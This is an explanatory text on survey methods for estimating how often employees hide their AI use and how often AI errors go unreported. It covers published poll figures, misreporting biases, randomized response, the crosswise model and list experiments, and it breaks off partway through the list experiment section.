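# Estimating concealed AI use and unreported AI failures inside organizations

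## What gets hidden, and what an estimate of it means

Many people use AI tools such as ChatGPT at work, and some of them keep it from their employer. This is concealed AI use, whether or not a rule forbids it. An unreported failure is an error or harmful action by an AI system that never reached the channel meant to record it, such as an incident form or a help desk. Managers and auditors want numbers for both, but neither is recorded, so someone has to estimate them. Survey researchers have studied hidden conduct for decades, mostly subjects like tax evasion, drug use and cheating. Their methods transfer fairly well to AI use but less well to failures, because survey respondents can't report errors they never noticed.

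The simplest method is the direct question, a survey question whose answer reveals the respondent's own conduct. Across surveys that used direct questions, the share of respondents reporting hidden or forbidden AI use at work ranged from just under 10% to 71%.

### What the published figures measure

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne study partly funded by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, reports that 57% of employees are not open about their AI use. Fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). Deloitte, a competitor of KPMG, surveyed UK workers in 2026 and found that almost one in ten did something that sounds similar (Claims Journal, *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds*,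 2026). *Workers are so keen on using AI at work* (Woollacott, 2026) cites a different figure from the same Deloitte survey, 31%.

Companies that sell workplace software have also paid for polls. PagerDuty, whose products help IT teams handle outages, published *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026), based on a poll by Wakefield Research. Microsoft, which sells the Copilot assistant, commissioned a poll from Censuswide in October 2025, and Neowin's *Shadow AI use by UK employees saves billions* gives the main results. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they’ve developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported a poll that Propeller Insights ran for WalkMe, which makes software that guides staff through other software.

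| Source | Sponsor | Who answered | What counted as a yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | University of Melbourne, KPMG | 32,352 workers in 47 countries | Avoided revealing AI use, or presented AI content as one's own | 57% |
| Claims Journal | Deloitte | 25,000 UK workers | Used an AI tool that the employer bans or would disapprove of | almost 10% |
| Woollacott | Deloitte | Same survey | Uses generative AI without the employer's knowledge | 31% |
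| PagerDuty | PagerDuty | 1,250 non-IT office staff at firms with revenue of $500 million or more, in four countries | Among those who had used AI for work: used AI tools despite believing that company policy did not allow it | 66% |
| PagerDuty | PagerDuty | Same survey | Shared AI-assisted work without disclosing the AI | 38% |
| Neowin | Microsoft | 2,003 UK employees | Used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | 71% |
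| Lichtenberg | WalkMe | 2,037 working US adults | Passed off AI-generated work as one's own | 32.5% |

Much of the disagreement arises because the questions cover different conduct. Some concern concealed use, which can include hiding the use of an assistant the company licenses. Others concern unsanctioned use, meaning use of an AI tool that the employer has banned or not approved, even if it happens in front of a manager. Non-disclosure is a third category, in which a person doesn't mention using AI but would say so if asked.

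The 57% figure mixes non-disclosure with concealment. Gillespie and colleagues asked workers how often they had avoided revealing their use of AI tools, and how often they had presented AI-generated content as their own. They set no time period and counted "rarely" as a yes, so the 57% includes a person who once pasted an AI-written paragraph into an email without comment. The base is also a little unclear. Gillespie and colleagues introduce these questions with "employees who use AI" but then give most results as shares of employees, so the 57% is probably a share of AI users. People who repeat the figure tend to omit these details. In the opinion piece *Why your employees are lying about using AI*, Redelinghuys (2026), a manager at a security vendor, replaces the original "or" with "and", reporting that 57% of employees hide their AI use and pass the output off as their own, and describes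 this as active concealment.

*Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 300 users of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and similar tools. It separated passive non-disclosure (staying silent but answering honestly if asked) from active concealment (hiding the use even when asked). Across five kinds of task, including work tasks, school work and creative writing, 72% intended to stay silent and 54% intended to conceal. For a baseline task of looking up general information, the shares were 40% and 16%. These are stated intentions in an online study, so they are weak evidence about any actual workplace, but they show how much the definition of hiding can change an estimate. For the information task, counting silence as hiding would give a figure two and a half times as high as counting only active concealment, even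 with the same people answering.

The gap between estimates of unsanctioned use is harder to explain, because three polls cover the same country within about a year. Deloitte's figure for UK workers is almost 10%, Microsoft's is 71%, and the British part of the PagerDuty poll, published separately as PagerDuty (2026), gives 63%. Differences in who was counted explain only part of this. Deloitte found that 63% of all UK workers had used AI tools at work, so restricting its figure to AI users would raise it to about 15%. Wording probably explains much of Microsoft's figure, since a tool that nobody has ruled on is "unapproved" without being banned; Microsoft also reports that 28% of respondents said their company provided no approved option. PagerDuty's wording is close to Deloitte's, but its respondents were office staff at large companies, who presumably use AI more and work under more rules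 than the average British worker. Even so, that may not be enough to explain the difference between 15% and 63%.

Another PagerDuty result is a reason for caution. Among people who had used AI against policy, 48% said they had faced formal consequences such as a warning. That would mean nearly a third of all the office staff in the poll who had ever used AI for work had received a warning or worse. But Ailie Murray, an employment lawyer quoted in Claims Journal, says business concern about unauthorized use is in its "early days" and that employers often lack evidence when staff use ChatGPT on their own phones. It seems likely that some of PagerDuty's respondents agreed with statements in the poll whether or not they were true.

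People also have trouble classifying their own AI use. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 56% had used AI tools at work without knowing whether it was allowed. These people can't truthfully answer yes or no when asked whether they have used a banned tool, and their answers could change with how clearly their employer communicates its rules, even if their behavior stays the same.

Woollacott presents Deloitte's 31% figure for hidden use as a share of workers, while the headline of TechRadar's *‘Spend time humanizing the output... then shut up’* gives nearly a third of AI *users*. If the headline is right, about 20% of all UK workers use generative AI without their employer's knowledge (31% of the 63% who use it). Deloitte also found that fewer than 10% have used a tool that their employer bans or would disapprove of. Even if all of those people hide it, at least half of the hidden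 users are concealing use that they don't believe their employer objects to. This assumes people answer both questions equally honestly, which is doubtful because admitting to using a banned tool is riskier. Still, an organization that counts only policy violations would probably miss much of its concealed use.

### Why people misreport

*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people misreport in surveys, traces misreporting to three motives, all of which occur with AI at work.

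The most obvious reason to hide AI use is fear of material consequences. Claims Journal reports that Gloucestershire Police, an English force, dismissed a staff member who had used AI against its rules and had used personal accounts to get around blocked sites. Anyone else at that force who does the same has a good reason to answer "no" on a staff survey, even one that promises anonymity. In Deloitte's survey, 63% worried that their manager might think AI can do their job, and a worker with that worry may want to hide even approved use.

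Some people hide AI use to protect their social image, that is, to avoid other people's bad opinion. A consultant who drafts memos with the firm's own AI assistant may break no rule but still want colleagues to think the consultant wrote them. When PagerDuty asked staff who use AI why they would hide it, 33% chose avoiding scrutiny from managers or leadership, one of the most common answers. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues also supports this explanation, since the type of task affected people's intention to hide AI use mainly through how they expected others to judge them.

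Self-image can also lead people to underreport their AI use, even when no one else will ever see the answer. In a survey described in Canadian HR Reporter's *Nearly half of Canadian workers feel guilty using AI at work* (2026), about that share reported guilt. A translator who takes pride in the craft may tick "rarely" when "weekly" is true, because "weekly" is unpleasant to admit. Indirect questioning, a family of survey methods that estimate a group's conduct without revealing any one person's answer, can reduce the fear of dismissal or of a colleague's contempt. It helps much less when people would rather not admit their AI use to themselves.

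People can also overstate their AI use. Bursztyn and colleagues find that people overstate conduct that others approve of, such as voting, and many workplaces now approve of using AI. *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), from SHRM, the US association of human resources professionals, reports that 45% of entry-level and early-career staff feel pressure to use AI in their roles. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports employees lying about how much AI has helped them. In the WalkMe poll, 28.3% admitted to pretending to know AI in a meeting. At a company that rewards AI adoption, the same employees could easily overstate their AI use and understate their use of unapproved AI tools when surveyed. A higher figure is therefore evidence of more honest answers only if respondents clearly see the conduct as something to be ashamed of.

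Changes over time are just as ambiguous. The share of US workers who told WalkMe that they had passed off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. Lichtenberg quotes the company's interpretation that workers are becoming "more comfortable" rather than more deceptive. The fall could mean that fewer workers did it, that fewer were willing to admit it, or that fewer thought of what they did as passing work off. A direct question can't distinguish between these explanations.

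### Prevalence, error rates and chance

Prevalence is the share of people who have done something in a stated period. Incidence is the number of events in a stated period, often per user or per task. The period matters a lot: in Microsoft's poll 71% had used unapproved tools at some point, but 51% did so every week. Prevalence can't be turned into incidence without more information. Gillespie and colleagues found that 56% of employees had made mistakes in their work because of AI. One wrong date two years ago counts the same in that 56% as a wrong figure every afternoon, so the number of mistakes could be almost anything. (For the same reason, the share of people who hide AI use can differ widely from the share of tasks on which they hide it.)

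A false negative is a person who did the thing but is counted as not having done it. A false positive is a person who did not do it but is counted as having done it. The corresponding rates have different bases, which trips people up: the false negative rate is a share of those who did it, and the false positive rate is a share of those who didn't. Bursztyn and colleagues illustrate the scale of the problem with a study of businesses in Uganda, where 85% of the tax evaders denied evading tax when asked directly. If $\pi$ is the true prevalence, $f_n$ the false negative rate and $f_p$ the false positive rate, then the share of people who answer yes is

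$$\lambda = \pi(1 - f_n) + (1 - \pi)f_p.$$

Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees conceal AI use. If 40% of the 300 deny it and 2% of the other 700 say yes by mistake, a survey gets 180 true admissions and 14 false ones, for an estimate of 19.4% when the truth is 30%. Now suppose the survey asks about something only 10 of the 1,000 have done, such as pasting a client's medical records into a public chatbot. With the same error rates, it gets 6 true admissions and about 20 false ones. The estimate is 2.6% when the truth is 1%, and about three quarters of the people who said yes hadn't done it. The same error rates therefore make the survey understate common conduct and overstate rare conduct. Correcting the estimates requires knowing $f_n$ and $f_p$, and measuring those directly requires knowing what individual respondents really did.

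The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically move if chance had picked a different set of respondents. For a simple random sample of $n$ people and a share $p$, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. PagerDuty gives a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points for its 1,250 respondents. That margin is 1.96 standard errors for a share of 50%, so the standard error is 1.4 points. For the 250 people in the UK sample, the margin is 6.2 points. Chance could have moved the British figure of 63% by several points, but it can't explain the gap between 63% and Deloitte's 10%.

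A larger sample shrinks the standard error but doesn't reduce the bias from dishonest answers, which the standard error doesn't measure. With 32,352 workers, the standard error on the 57% would be about 0.3 percentage points under simple random sampling. The true value is somewhat larger, since a survey across 47 countries isn't a simple random sample. This is still a very precise estimate of how many people will say yes to those questions. Gillespie and colleagues warn that their findings may understate the extent of such use because of social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that looks better.

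### From a failure to a public record

Dishonesty is only one of several obstacles to estimating AI failures. Suppose an analyst asks an AI assistant to summarize a client's accounts, and the summary contains a wrong revenue figure. The public will learn of this only if someone notices the error, recognizes that the AI produced it, and reports it inside the organization, and someone there then reports it to a regulator or a public incident database. Some failures are lost at each step. The invented numbers below show the arithmetic for one organization over one year.

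| Stage | Failures remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Occurs | 1,000 | |
| Someone notices it | 400 | 40% |
| Someone recognizes it as the AI's | 200 | 50% |
| Someone reports it internally | 60 | 30% |
| Someone reports it outside | 6 | 10% |

Noticing an AI error depends on checking the output, and 66% of employees in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it. Recognizing the error as the AI's is a separate step, because a person can find a wrong figure and take it for their own typing error. Lichtenberg describes the friction of badly integrated AI tools surfacing later as a missed deadline, or as a bad decision that "someone quietly blames on themselves". Dan Adika, WalkMe's chief executive, argues in the same article that people seize on an AI's errors while tolerating a higher rate of human ones. Staff with that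 habit might instead blame the AI for their own mistakes, which the table assumes never happens.

Concealed AI use makes AI failures less likely to be recognized and less likely to be reported. Redelinghuys argues that an employee who presents AI output as their own removes the signal that would show others where an error came from. A reviewer who finds the wrong revenue figure takes it for a colleague's mistake and corrects it. The analyst may know that the error came from AI, but reporting it would mean admitting to the AI use, so any reason to hide the use is also a reason not to report the failure. Two departments with the same tools and the same failures could therefore have very different numbers of internal reports, with fewer from the department where people have more to fear from disclosure. Whether an internal report leads to an outside one depends on different people with different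 incentives, including laws that require some organizations to report some kinds of incident.

A staff survey about AI failures can count at most the 200 that somebody recognized as the AI's. If everyone answered honestly and no two people counted the same event, the survey would show that 140 of these never entered the internal channel. A question about errors of any cause might also pick up some of the other 200 that people noticed, mixed in with ordinary human mistakes. No questionnaire can count the 600 that nobody noticed, however well it protects respondents.

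This affects the reporting ratio, which is the number of reported failures divided by the estimated number that occurred. The internal ratio is 60 in 200, or 30%, using the survey's estimate, but 60 in 1,000, or 6%, using the true total. An organization that relied on its staff survey would think its reporting was five times as complete as it is.

The number of reports is a poor guide to trends for a similar reason. Suppose the organization trains people to check AI output, and they notice 600 of the 1,000 failures instead of 400. If the later percentages stay the same, internal reports rise from 60 to 90 and outside reports from 6 to 9. Someone who saw only the reports would conclude that failures had risen by half that year, although the AI failed as often as before.

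## Randomized answers and the crosswise model

An estimate from a direct question can be far off because nobody knows how many respondents lie. Randomized response tries to reduce lying by adding random errors to the answers with a probability that the analyst knows. One person's "yes" then proves little, but the analyst can still correct the group total for the expected errors. Respondents who understand that their own answer reveals little have less reason to lie.

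### What the respondent sees

The idea goes back to 1965, when Warner, in *Randomized Response*, proposed handing each interviewee a spinner. The interviewee spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether the arrow points to the group that the interviewee belongs to. It is easier to explain with two opposite statements on the dial:

> Spin the arrow where nobody can see it. It will stop on statement A or statement B.
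>
> A. I used an unapproved AI tool for work in the past 30 days.
>
> B. I did not use an unapproved AI tool for work in the past 30 days.
>
> Is the statement it stopped on true for you? Yes / No

Suppose statement A covers three quarters of the dial. Someone who used an unapproved tool will then say "yes" with probability 75%, and someone who didn't will say "yes" with probability 25%.

In forced response, a later variant, chance sometimes dictates the answer:

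> Toss two coins where nobody can see them.
>
> Two heads: tick "Yes", whatever the truth is.
>
> Two tails: tick "No", whatever the truth is.
>
> One head and one tail: answer truthfully.
>
> I used an unapproved AI tool for work in the past 30 days. Yes / No

A quarter of respondents have to tick "Yes", a quarter have to tick "No", and half answer the question. *Plagiarism in student papers and cheating on exams* (Jann, 2011) uses this split as an illustration. With it, people who used an unapproved tool tick "Yes" 75% of the time, and the others 25%.

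Coins are awkward in an online survey because people have to leave the computer to find one. A virtual coin or wheel is easier, but the software could record the result. Höglinger, Jann and Diekmann (2016), in *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys*, devised a method that avoids this for a survey of Swiss students about cheating. The screen shows twelve numbered fields, and the respondent silently picks one. A click then reveals an instruction in every field, and the respondent follows the one in the chosen field. The software cannot record which field the respondent chose, which probably matters even more when the employer owns both the laptop and the survey account.

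Yu, Tian and Tang (2008), in *Two new models for survey sampling with sensitive characteristic*, did away with the device. In their crosswise model, a harmless fact about the respondent supplies the randomness:

> A. I used an unapproved AI tool for work in the past 30 days.
>
> B. My mother was born in October, November or December.
>
> Compare your answers to A and B. Are they the same or different?
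>
> Same (both true or both false) / Different (one true, one false)

About 25% of mothers were born in those three months, so someone who used an unapproved tool answers "different" 75% of the time, compared with 25% for someone who didn't. The design works on paper as well as online, and nobody has to answer "yes".

With these settings, the three designs have the same two rates, 75% and 25%. They are mathematically identical as long as everyone follows the instructions, so any difference in their results comes from how people react to the designs.

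### From answers to an estimate

Let $a$ be the probability of a "yes" from someone who did the thing, and $b$ the probability of a "yes" from someone who didn't. If $\pi$ is the true prevalence, the expected share of "yes" answers is

$$\lambda = \pi a + (1 - \pi) b.$$

This is the equation for a direct question again, with $a = 1 - f_n$ and $b = f_p$. The difference is that the designer of the survey chooses $a$ and $b$. Solving for $\pi$ and putting in the observed share $\hat\lambda$ gives

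$$\hat\pi = \frac{\hat\lambda - b}{a - b}.$$

In words, the estimate is the observed share of "yes" minus the false "yes" rate, divided by the difference between the two "yes" rates. For the crosswise model, analysts usually count the answer "same" instead. If the harmless statement is true for a share $p$ of people, the expected share of "same" is $\lambda = \pi p + (1 - \pi)(1 - p)$, and so

$$\hat\pi = \frac{\hat\lambda + p - 1}{2p - 1}.$$

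Suppose 1,000 employees answer the crosswise question above and 60% choose "same". The estimate is $(0.60 + 0.25 - 1)/(0.50 - 1) = 30\%$. The general formula gives the same result if "different" counts as "yes": $(0.40 - 0.25)/(0.75 - 0.25) = 30\%$.

The variance, which is the square of the standard error, has two parts, as Yu and colleagues show:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\pi) = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{n} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n(2p-1)^2}.$$

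The first part is the ordinary sampling variance of an honest direct question. The second is the price of the added noise, and in this example it makes up 78% of the total. The standard error is 3.1 percentage points, against 1.4 points if all 1,000 people had answered a direct question honestly. For equal precision, the crosswise survey would need about 4.6 times as many respondents. (Warner gives a similar figure for his spinner. At a true prevalence of 50% and $p = 0.75$, it takes about 400 interviews to match 100 honest direct answers.)

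The crosswise model gives imprecise estimates for small groups. Jann tried it on the audience of a talk, asking whether they had ever falsified data or results. Of 51 people, 35 answered "same", which gave an estimate that 22.1% had done so, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3% to 41.8%. A manager surveying a department of 50 would get a similarly wide interval.

The comparison with honest direct answers is a bit unfair, because people use these methods when they expect dishonest answers. In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 employees, the direct question gave 19.4% when the truth was 30%. A crosswise estimate with a standard error of 3.1 points would rarely miss by that much. The two methods can also be compared by root mean squared error, which combines bias and chance error. By this measure, with 1,000 respondents and a true prevalence of 30%, the crosswise model is more accurate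 if more than about 9% of those who did it would deny it when asked directly. With 200 respondents, the threshold rises to about 21%. These figures assume that nobody confesses falsely to the direct question and, more doubtfully, that everyone follows the crosswise instructions.

The crosswise formula also requires the right value of $p$ and a harmless fact that is unrelated to the sensitive one. Errors in $p$ matter most when the conduct is rare. If the formula assumes that 25% of the mothers were born in those months but 27% were, a true prevalence of 5% would produce an estimate of 8.6%.

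### Privacy and its price

The likelihood ratio measures how much a single answer reveals about the person who gave it. In the crosswise example, people who used an unapproved tool are three times as likely to answer "different" as people who didn't, so the ratio is 3. If a manager thinks there is a 30% chance that an employee used such a tool, and then learns that the employee answered "different", the manager should raise that estimate to 56%. If the employee answered "same", the estimate should fall from 30% to about 13%.

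Atsusaka and Stevenson (2021), in *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents*, write that the crosswise model "fully protects" privacy. This is true in that no answer proves anything, but a rise in probability from 30% to 56% could be enough for a suspicious manager. The protection also fails if someone can look up the mother's birthday.

Computer scientists express the same thing through local differential privacy, a guarantee that no answer can shift the odds about a person by more than a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means more privacy. Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, who adapt randomized response to watermarks in AI-written text, give the value for any pair of "yes" rates:

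$$\varepsilon = \max\left\{\ln\frac{a}{b},\ \ln\frac{1-b}{1-a}\right\}.$$

The formula takes the larger of two logarithms because both answers must be protected. With rates of 75% and 25%, both logarithms are $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Under hard garbling, the survey software changes a known share of "no" answers to "yes". Any "no" that remains must have been the respondent's original answer, so $\varepsilon$ is infinite even though a "yes" is well protected.

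More privacy always makes the estimate less precise. The table below shows this for different numbers of birth months in the harmless statement, assuming 1,000 respondents, a true prevalence of 30%, and equally common birth months.

| Months in the statement | True for | Likelihood ratio | $\varepsilon$ | Standard error (points) | Sample needed, compared with honest direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
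| 1 | 8% | 11 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 17% | 5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.5 times |
| 3 | 25% | 3 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 4.6 times |
| 4 | 33% | 2 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 10.5 times |
| 5 | 42% | 1.4 | 0.3 | 9.5 | 43 times |

At six months, the answers contain no information. Han and Hashimoto note that designs with symmetric rates, such as 75% and 25%, have the smallest variance of any two-answer design with the same $\varepsilon$. So no other two-answer design would improve the numbers in the table, at least while people comply.

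Whether people comply presumably depends on how private the survey feels, which isn't the same as $\varepsilon$. Höglinger and colleagues gave some students slightly more protection than others and found no sign that it changed their answers, although the variation was small. In another of their designs, the respondent picks an acquaintance and uses the first digit of that person's house number as the random number. The digits 1 to 4 come up about 70% of the time, and people are likely to underestimate this, so they may feel safer than they are. An employer might gain some precision from this design, but would have to be comfortable with staff overestimating their protection.

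The likelihood ratio in the table is for a single answer. If a survey asks about the same conduct three times, with new coin tosses each time, the ratios can multiply to 27. A mother's birthday never changes, so repeating the crosswise question above doesn't multiply the ratios. But if an employee honestly answers "same" in March and "different" in April, anyone who can link the answers knows that the employee's AI use changed.

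### Self-protective "no" answers

The formulas for forced response don't account for people who break the rules. Someone who has never used an unapproved AI tool may toss two heads and have to tick "Yes". To some people this feels like lying, or like confessing to something they didn't do, so they tick "No" instead. Someone who did use such a tool can also tick "No" regardless of the coins. Jann points out that always answering "No" is the dominant strategy for anyone who cares mainly about self-protection.

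The effect on the estimate is large. Suppose a share $s$ of all respondents always tick "No", and that this habit is equally common among those who used an unapproved tool and those who didn't. With the two-coin design, the expected estimate is

$$\pi - s\left(\pi + \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If 10% of respondents always tick "No", the estimate is 22% when the true prevalence is 30%, and −0.5% when it is 5%. The formula subtracts the expected share of forced "yes" answers, so the estimate can fall below zero when too few people give them.

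This seems to have happened in the Swiss student survey. Höglinger and colleagues asked about five kinds of misconduct with two versions of forced response, and three of the ten estimates were negative, the lowest at about −4%. They conclude that many respondents answered "no" when they were instructed to say "yes".

A negative estimate doesn't prove this by itself. Chance alone would make more than a third of estimates negative if the true prevalence were 1%, the rates were 75% and 25%, and all 1,000 respondents followed the instructions. Yu and colleagues recommend replacing a negative estimate with zero, which is sensible if the model holds. Höglinger and colleagues leave theirs negative, arguing that setting them to zero would hide a problem with the data. The raw figure is more useful to anyone who has to judge a survey.

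Jann describes a correction for respondents who always say "no". The survey randomly splits respondents into two groups with different shares of forced "yes". Suppose the share of forced "no" is 25% in both groups, while the share of forced "yes" is 25% in the first and 50% in the second. Only people who didn't do the thing and follow the instructions should say "yes" more often in the second group. If the observed "yes" share rises from 27.5% to 47.5%, that is a 20-point rise from a 25-point change, so these people are 80% of respondents. They account for 20 of the 27.5 points of "yes" in the first group. The other 7.5 points must come from people who did it and follow the instructions. That group says "yes" 75% of the time, so it makes up 10% of respondents. The remaining 10% always say "no". Nobody can tell how many of them did it, so the true prevalence is between 10% and 20%.

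This works well in theory, but it needs a lot of data. Jann fitted a variant to the Swiss data, where the shares of forced answers differed only slightly between groups. The estimate for taking drugs to enhance exam performance rose from 0.6% to 16.7%. The estimated share of people who disobey a forced "yes" was 89%, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. For copying in exams, the estimate of that share was −9.5%.

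Another remedy is the unrelated question design, in which some respondents, chosen at random, answer a harmless question instead of the sensitive one, such as whether their mother's birthday is in the first half of the year. Nobody then has to give a false answer, but "no" is still the safest response.

### Random answering in the crosswise model

The crosswise model's main advantage over forced response is that it has no obviously safe answer, since neither "same" nor "different" sounds like an admission. But the two answers also mean little to respondents who haven't read the instructions carefully, who may just pick one.

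People who pick at random choose "same" half the time. Put 50% into the crosswise formula and it returns a prevalence of 50%, whatever $p$ is. The formula therefore treats random answerers as if half of them had used an unapproved tool. If a share $r$ of respondents answer at random, the expected estimate is

$$(1 - r)\pi + \tfrac{r}{2}.$$

With a true prevalence of 5% and 20% of respondents answering at random, the expected estimate is $0.8 \times 5\% + 10\% = 14\%$, nearly three times the true figure. If nobody at the company had used an unapproved tool, the estimate would still be 10%. At a true prevalence of 30%, the same rate of random answering adds only 4 percentage points.

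Random answering seems to be common. Atsusaka and Stevenson cite estimates that between 12% and 30% of respondents in crosswise surveys are inattentive. They recalculated 49 published crosswise estimates of sensitive conduct from 21 studies under different assumed levels of inattention. Many of the studies would show a statistically significant difference from direct questioning only if fewer than 20% of their respondents answered at random. A crosswise estimate that is higher than a direct one could therefore reflect more honesty or more confusion.

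If $r$ were known, the estimate could be corrected by subtracting $r/2$ and dividing the result by $1 - r$. In the example, $(0.14 - 0.10)/0.8$ gives back 5%. The published corrections differ mainly in how they estimate $r$.

One approach is to ask people directly whether they answered at random. This assumes that careless respondents will read that question carefully and admit they were careless. In simulations in Atsusaka and Stevenson's online appendix, the approach works only if nobody lies about answering at random. Dropping everyone who fails a comprehension check gives the right figure only if carelessness is unrelated to the sensitive conduct.

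Atsusaka and Stevenson instead add an anchor question, a second crosswise question whose sensitive statement is true for almost nobody. For AI use at work, it might pair "I sold my employer's data to an AI company in the past 30 days" with "My best friend was born in January, February or March". If everyone paid attention, 75% would answer "same". Suppose only 70% do. Random answers have moved the share a fifth of the way from 75% to 50%, so about 20% of respondents answered at random. When both harmless statements have the same probability, the corrected estimate simplifies to

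$$\hat\pi = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\hat\lambda - 0.5}{\hat\lambda' - 0.5}\right),$$

where $\hat\lambda$ is the share of "same" on the main question and $\hat\lambda'$ the share on the anchor question. In the example these are 68% and 70%, which gives 5%.

The correction needs several assumptions:

- Random answerers choose "same" half the time. Careless people tend to pick whatever comes first, but showing the two options in random order takes care of that.
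- The anchor statement really is true for nobody, or for a known share.
- The same proportion of people pay attention to both questions. This is more plausible if the two look alike and appear in random order.
- Neither question changes how people answer the other. An outlandish anchor statement could make the whole survey feel like an investigation.

The correction also makes the estimate less precise, because researchers have to estimate the share of people who answer at random too. In Atsusaka and Stevenson's simulations, corrected confidence intervals were about 1.3 times as long as uncorrected ones. The loss of precision is greater when the conduct is rare. In the example, with 1,000 respondents, the standard error rises from about 3.0 to 4.8 points. The confidence interval around the corrected figure of 5% then runs from below zero to about 14%, so the survey can't rule out that nobody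 used an unapproved tool.

The corrected figure also describes only the people who paid attention, because a random answer contains no information about the person who gave it. Suppose 5% of the 800 attentive employees used an unapproved tool and 25% of the 200 inattentive ones did. The true prevalence in the company would be 9%, but the corrected estimate would still center on 5%. Atsusaka and Stevenson report that their estimator recovers the true prevalence even when people with the sensitive trait are less attentive. But their simulations hold the prevalence among attentive respondents fixed, so the "true" prevalence there seems to be the figure for attentive respondents. This could matter at work, since someone who rushes through staff surveys may well also ignore the AI policy.

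### The extended crosswise model

Researchers extended the crosswise model in 2018 so that the data could reveal some kinds of failure to follow the instructions. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues, 2024) describes how the survey randomly splits respondents into two halves, with complementary probabilities for the harmless statement. One half might read that their mother was born in October, November or December, and the other half that she was born in one of the other nine months. If everyone follows the instructions, the share of "same" answers in the first half should equal the share of "different" answers in the second, apart from chance. If some people always choose "different", both halves have too many of those answers and the two shares no longer match.

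Sayed and colleagues applied this test to four surveys of elite athletes about doping, with between 325 and 915 respondents each, and all four surveys failed. The data suggested that between 9% and 13% of athletes answered "different" regardless of the truth, which weakens the argument that the crosswise model gives respondents no way to evade the question.

However, the test doesn't detect random answering, which pulls both shares toward 50% by the same amount and so leaves them equal. To measure random answering, Sayed and colleagues used a control question in the same format about something that isn't sensitive, and fixed the answer to the harmless statement as well. Respondents memorized one of five numbers and then said whether it appeared in a second list, which contained either all five or none, so the researchers knew the correct response for each person. About half of the people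 who answer at random get it right by luck, so their share of respondents should be twice the error rate.

This is more precise than an anchor question because the control answers contain no deliberate noise. In the example with 1,000 respondents and a true prevalence of 5%, the corrected standard error would be about 3.7 points instead of 4.8. But the method assumes that everyone knows the right answer to the control question. The athletes had to confirm that they were licensed or accredited, and some apparently didn't know they were. Doubling the error rate to estimate random answering would have given 25% to 39%.

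Sayed and colleagues therefore estimated doping both with and without the people who got the control question wrong. Leaving these people out removes about half of the random answerers, so the estimate should drop by about half of the bias. Subtracting the same drop again should remove the rest. In one survey, leaving them out lowered the estimate from 13.0% to 11.4%, and subtracting another 1.6 points gave 9.8%. This works only if athletes who didn't know they were licensed are as likely to dope as the others.

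They also gave less weight to people who finished quickly, assuming that the fastest respondent had a 90% chance of answering at random and a respondent of median speed had a 10% chance. The researchers chose those percentages themselves, but other values changed the results relatively little. With every correction applied, the estimates fell by 25% to 36% in three surveys. In the fourth, described above, the estimate fell from the original 16.6% to 5.5%, with a confidence interval of 0% to 17.7%.

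For future surveys, they suggest a control question that everyone can answer with certainty, such as whether a picture on the screen shows an airplane. An employer could easily copy this. The correction would still assume that people answer the question about AI use as attentively as the airplane question, even though it is longer and less pleasant to think about.

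## List experiments and ballot-bag surveys

In a list experiment, respondents read a few statements and say how many are true for them, but not which ones. This is simpler than the unusual instructions used in randomized response and the crosswise model, which a fair number of people don't follow. Researchers have used list experiments to study racism, vote buying, illegal migration and, more recently, AI use by students and crowd workers.

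### Counting true statements

The survey software randomly splits the staff into two groups. The control group sees four harmless statements:

> How many of these statements were true for you in the past 30 days? Please give only the number, not which ones.
>
> - I ate lunch at my desk at least once.
> - I kept a to-do list on paper.
> - I kept a to-do list on my phone.
> - I took an online course in my own time.

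The treatment group sees the same question and the same four statements, plus the sensitive item:

> - I used an AI tool for work and kept it from my employer.

An employee in the treatment group who answers "3" may have hidden AI use and done two of the other things, or may have done three of the other things without hiding AI use.

Suppose the four harmless statements are true for 80%, 50%, 45% and 20% of staff. The control group's average count will then be about 1.95. If the treatment group averages 2.25, the extra 0.30 must come from the added statement, so an estimated 30% of staff concealed AI use.

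More formally, let $H$ be the number of harmless statements that are true for a person, and let $Z$ be 1 if the sensitive item is true and 0 if it isn't. People in the control group report $H$, and people in the treatment group report $H + Z$. Because chance decides who is in which group, the expected value of $H$ is the same in both and cancels out:

$$E[H + Z] - E[H] = E[Z] = \pi.$$

The estimate is therefore the treatment group's average count minus the control group's, $\hat\pi = \bar Y_1 - \bar Y_0$.

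A list experiment rests on two assumptions, which Blair and Imai (2012), in *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments*, call "no design effect" and "no liars". The first is that adding the AI statement does not change how many of the other four statements a person counts. The second is that people who hid AI use include it in their total. People can be dishonest about the harmless statements, as long as the two groups are equally dishonest about them.

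### The cost in precision

The standard error of the estimate depends on how much the counts vary within each group:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_0^2}{n_0}}.$$

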